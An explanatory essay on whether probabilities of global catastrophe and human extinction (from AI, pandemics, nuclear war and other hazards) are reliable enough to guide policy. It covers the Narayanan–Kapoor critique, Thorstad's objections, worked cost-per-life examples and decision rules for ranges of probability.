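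RAND concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising. It expected the risks from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay constant or fall, so the increase comes from the other four hazards. Because RAND assesses each hazard separately, a fall in one can't hide a rise in another, as it can with the Clock.

But knowing that a risk is increasing is not enough to know how large it is or how much it has grown. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual risk of nuclear war rises from 1% to 1.1% and the risk from some new technology rises from 0.001% to 0.002%. Both risks are "increasing", and the second has doubled, but the increase in the first is 100 times as large. An official dividing a budget between them would need the figures as well as the direction.

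## Do such probabilities mean anything, and should policy rely on them?

Officials can find dozens of estimates of the probability of human extinction, most of them based on somebody's judgement. Some critics think officials should ignore these estimates. Other people reply that officials can't avoid using a probability, because any decision about what to spend or forbid implies one.

### The case against the numbers

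The best-known critics are Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who write only about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they don't object to companies using such forecasts. But a government has to explain why it restricts what people may do, and they think nobody can justify these numbers well enough for that.

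An insurer can justify a price by pointing to thousands of accidents involving similar drivers. No comparable record exists for AI. We can't infer from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists can also use theory to extrapolate from small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists.

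That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whose judgement to trust on rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. She would overrate a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Suppose each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They would need to answer about a hundred million questions under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under Brier scoring, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better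 score.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection has inflated the estimates. Inflated estimates could do a lot of damage, because a government that accepts even a 1% chance of billions of deaths can use a cost-benefit calculation to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. They argue that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

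David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt, makes a similar complaint about other hazards, especially engineered pandemics. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he argues that high estimates such as Ord's come with very little evidence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that newer warnings about AI and biology also rest on limited evidence, since no real attack of this kind has happened.

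People often respond that a hazard surely deserves a probability of at least 1%, which is enough to make it important if the stakes are high. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He thinks the claims about these hazards were implausible to begin with and that nobody has produced enough evidence to change that. If he is right, 1% is a strong claim that its supporters have to argue for.

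One objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies his distinction to advanced AI. Under Knight's uncertainty, we can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King describe a more severe kind, "radical uncertainty", in which we can't even list all the events that matter.

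If we deal with ignorance by treating every possibility as equally likely, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections all fail: technical barriers to building it, a decision by society not to build it, successful alignment, and human oversight. Someone who knows nothing about any of them might give each an even chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones had failed, for a total risk of one in 16. If she had counted the first two as a single protection, she would have said one in eight, despite knowing just as little.

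### The defence

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. If a government refuses to fund a cheap precaution because it considers a disaster too unlikely, it has implicitly put an upper limit on the disaster's probability, and writing that limit down lets other people dispute it.

People's actions don't necessarily show what they believe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned risks of about 10–25% but kept developing AI. They may have believed those figures but thought others would build it if they didn't.

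Refusing to use numbers also leaves officials with words, which can hide large disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 20–45%. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that the IPCC's "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The term would therefore cover extinction risks of 6%, 1% and 0.01%.

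Without an official scale, people can disagree even more. In 1951 a group of CIA analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent later asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Numbers also make it easier to see when people change their minds. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could react to satellite pictures and troop movements. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that there is hardly any such evidence about extinction, so estimates mostly reflect what people believed at the start.

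Their argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because the trillion questions are necessary only if the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough under Brier scoring, or about 800 if every question concerned an event that rare. Organisers could run such a test by asking, for example, whether particular volcanoes will erupt this month.

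Smaller probabilities require much longer tests. If one forecaster always says one in a million and another always says one in 10,000, the evidence would favour the first by 20 to 1 only after about 30,000 questions on which nothing happened. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting volcanoes would carry over to extinction. Tetlock's proliferation experts showed some skill over 25 years, but forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to whether they gave high or low risks for 2100.

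Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules encourage high answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the true risk is 1%, and a 60% chance that it is one in a million. Her expected score is best if she reports the mean, about 0.4%, although her median is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what she believes. But the mean is the better guide for deciding what to do.

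Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize such forecasts, make one themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if the probabilities are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable default for a government, but people can also reasonably object to being exposed to a danger they never agreed to.

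### A $10 billion programme

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The table shows the cost per life for three levels of risk and for less effective programmes. The tournament's experts gave a median risk of 6% and its superforecasters gave 1%, while Narayanan and Kapoor use 0.01% as an example of a lower figure.

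| Risk of extinction | Cut by a hundredth | Cut by a thousandth | Cut by a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2,100 | $21,000 | $210,000 |
| 1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 0.01% | $1.25 million | $12.5 million | $125 million |

Whether the disagreement matters to a funding decision depends on whose lives the official counts. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. An official who applied that figure to everyone in the world would fund the programme at all three levels of risk if it cut the risk by a hundredth. She would need to know only that the risk was above about one in 100,000. If she counted only the 340 million people in the United States, the cost per life saved at a risk of 0.01% would rise to about $29 million, and she would reject the programme, though she would still fund it at a risk of 1%.

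A donor might compare the programme with the best global health charities, which save a life for roughly $5,000. By that standard, the programme is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. The experts put the risk above that threshold and the superforecasters put it below, so the donor has to decide which group to believe.

Nobody has measured how much the programme would cut the risk either, and a 100-fold error in that figure changes the results in the table as much as a 100-fold error in the risk itself. The programme might even raise the risk. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by a hundredth, the average cut is a fifth of what it would be if the cut were certain, and the cost per life at a risk of 1% rises to $62,500. If the two chances are equal, the average cut is zero and the programme is worthless, whatever the risk.

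All this counts only people alive now. Including future generations usually makes reducing the risk look far more valuable, but Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three common mistakes inflate that value. One is to ignore background risk, the chance that another danger kills us in the next century even if we survive this one. He also discusses this mistake in the interview *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*.

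Suppose every century has the same risk of extinction, and a programme cuts this century's risk by 1% of its current level. If the risk is 20%, the programme lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, and surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, counting this one. If the risk is 1%, the programme lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, and surviving is worth 100 centuries. Multiplying the reduction by the number of centuries gives one hundredth of a century in both cases, so the programme is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. This is why Thorstad says, according to Vanderbilt University, that people who want to prioritise existential risk should stop trying to convince everyone that it is high.

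His opponents can reply that the risk may fall once humanity has got through a dangerous period, which would make surviving this century worth much more. The risk may also be lower than he assumes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If we find annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, humanity can expect to last about 5,500 years, three times as long as it would at the average of the two rates. Uncertainty about the risk therefore increases the expected length of humanity's future, which strengthens the case for protecting it.

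### When the probability is a range

Someone who finds a single probability too precise can use a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates one way to do this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, depending on the sides you haven't seen. Lohn calls the lowest possible probability, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the highest, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between them shows how much you don't know.

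For AI, he would have experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% therefore gives the same 25% probability as one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, although the second admits to knowing almost nothing. A policymaker would want to know the expert's level of ignorance as well as the probability.

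Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange results and that these numbers are as hard to estimate accurately as probabilities.

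Making decisions with a range of probabilities also requires a rule. A cautious rule rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. If the risk of extinction is put at 0.01% to 6% and a programme would cut it by a hundredth, the official who values every life at $13 million should fund the programme, since funding is better throughout the range. But for the donor, funding is better at 6% and worse at 0.01%, so the rule doesn't recommend either option. This happens more often with wider ranges.

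Another rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the example of two gambles. The probability of a payout is between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. Since the ranges overlap, the cautious rule can't choose between them, but maximin picks the second because its worst case is 40% rather than 30%.

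An article in Lawfare uses maximin to defend regulating AI without fully quantifying the risk. It argues that if a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The donor who followed maximin would act as if the risk were 6% and fund the programme. But maximin lets whoever proposes the highest credible figure determine the decision, and it gives no clear answer if both regulating and not regulating could end in catastrophe.

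A compromise is to give some weight to each end of the range. With equal weights, the donor gets 3% and funds the programme, but with only a third of the weight on the high end, she gets 2% and doesn't. The rule always gives an answer, but she has to choose the weight, and that choice is as subjective as the single probability she wanted to avoid.

Ranges can also mislead policymakers and journalists, who, according to Rowe and Beard, often convert them into single numbers or treat a wide range as a sign that they can ignore the risk. Barrett and colleagues' widest range for accidental nuclear war ran from 0.001% to 7% a year. Rowe and Beard think its high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

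### How much precision does a decision need?

A probability needs the least precision when it is used to draw attention to a hazard. Rowe and Beard point out that people who disagree about a probability may still agree on a lower bound, which can be enough to show that the hazard matters. The danger is that someone later bases a budget calculation on a figure meant to draw attention. Sienicki and Sienicki advise stating the period, assumptions, evidence and outcome with any extinction probability, because otherwise its precision can hide what people disagree about.

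Ranking hazards doesn't require exact probabilities. Ord puts engineered pandemics at one in 30 and nuclear war at one in 1,000. If the first is three times too high and the second three times too low, engineered pandemics still rank higher, at one in 90 against about one in 330. But a different method can change the ranking. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 0.014% for terrorism would put that part of the pandemic risk below Ord's figure for nuclear war.

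To set a budget, an official has to know how much each programme would reduce the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that analysts have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios, which makes it hard to use the analysts' work to set priorities or safety thresholds. According to GCRI's summary of Baum's view, quantifying a risk matters only when it could affect a decision, and an action with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

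In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan would require stronger justification for measures that act before there is clear evidence of harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software.

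*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers are useful whether AI develops like earlier technologies or becomes superintelligent. People who put the risk of extinction at 0.01% and people who put it at 10% could support all of these.

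But some choices can't satisfy both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, letting anyone download and run powerful models spreads power and strengthens defences, but that doing so could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while preparing to change course.

As an invented example, suppose that restricting open models would do $1 of harm if AI is a normal technology for every $100 of harm it would prevent if AI becomes superintelligent. Restriction would be worthwhile if the chance of superintelligence were above about 1%. Someone who accepted those figures but still opposed restriction would be implying that the chance is lower, unless she also counted the loss of freedom as a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor do count it, and say it is unclear how anyone could put a number on it.
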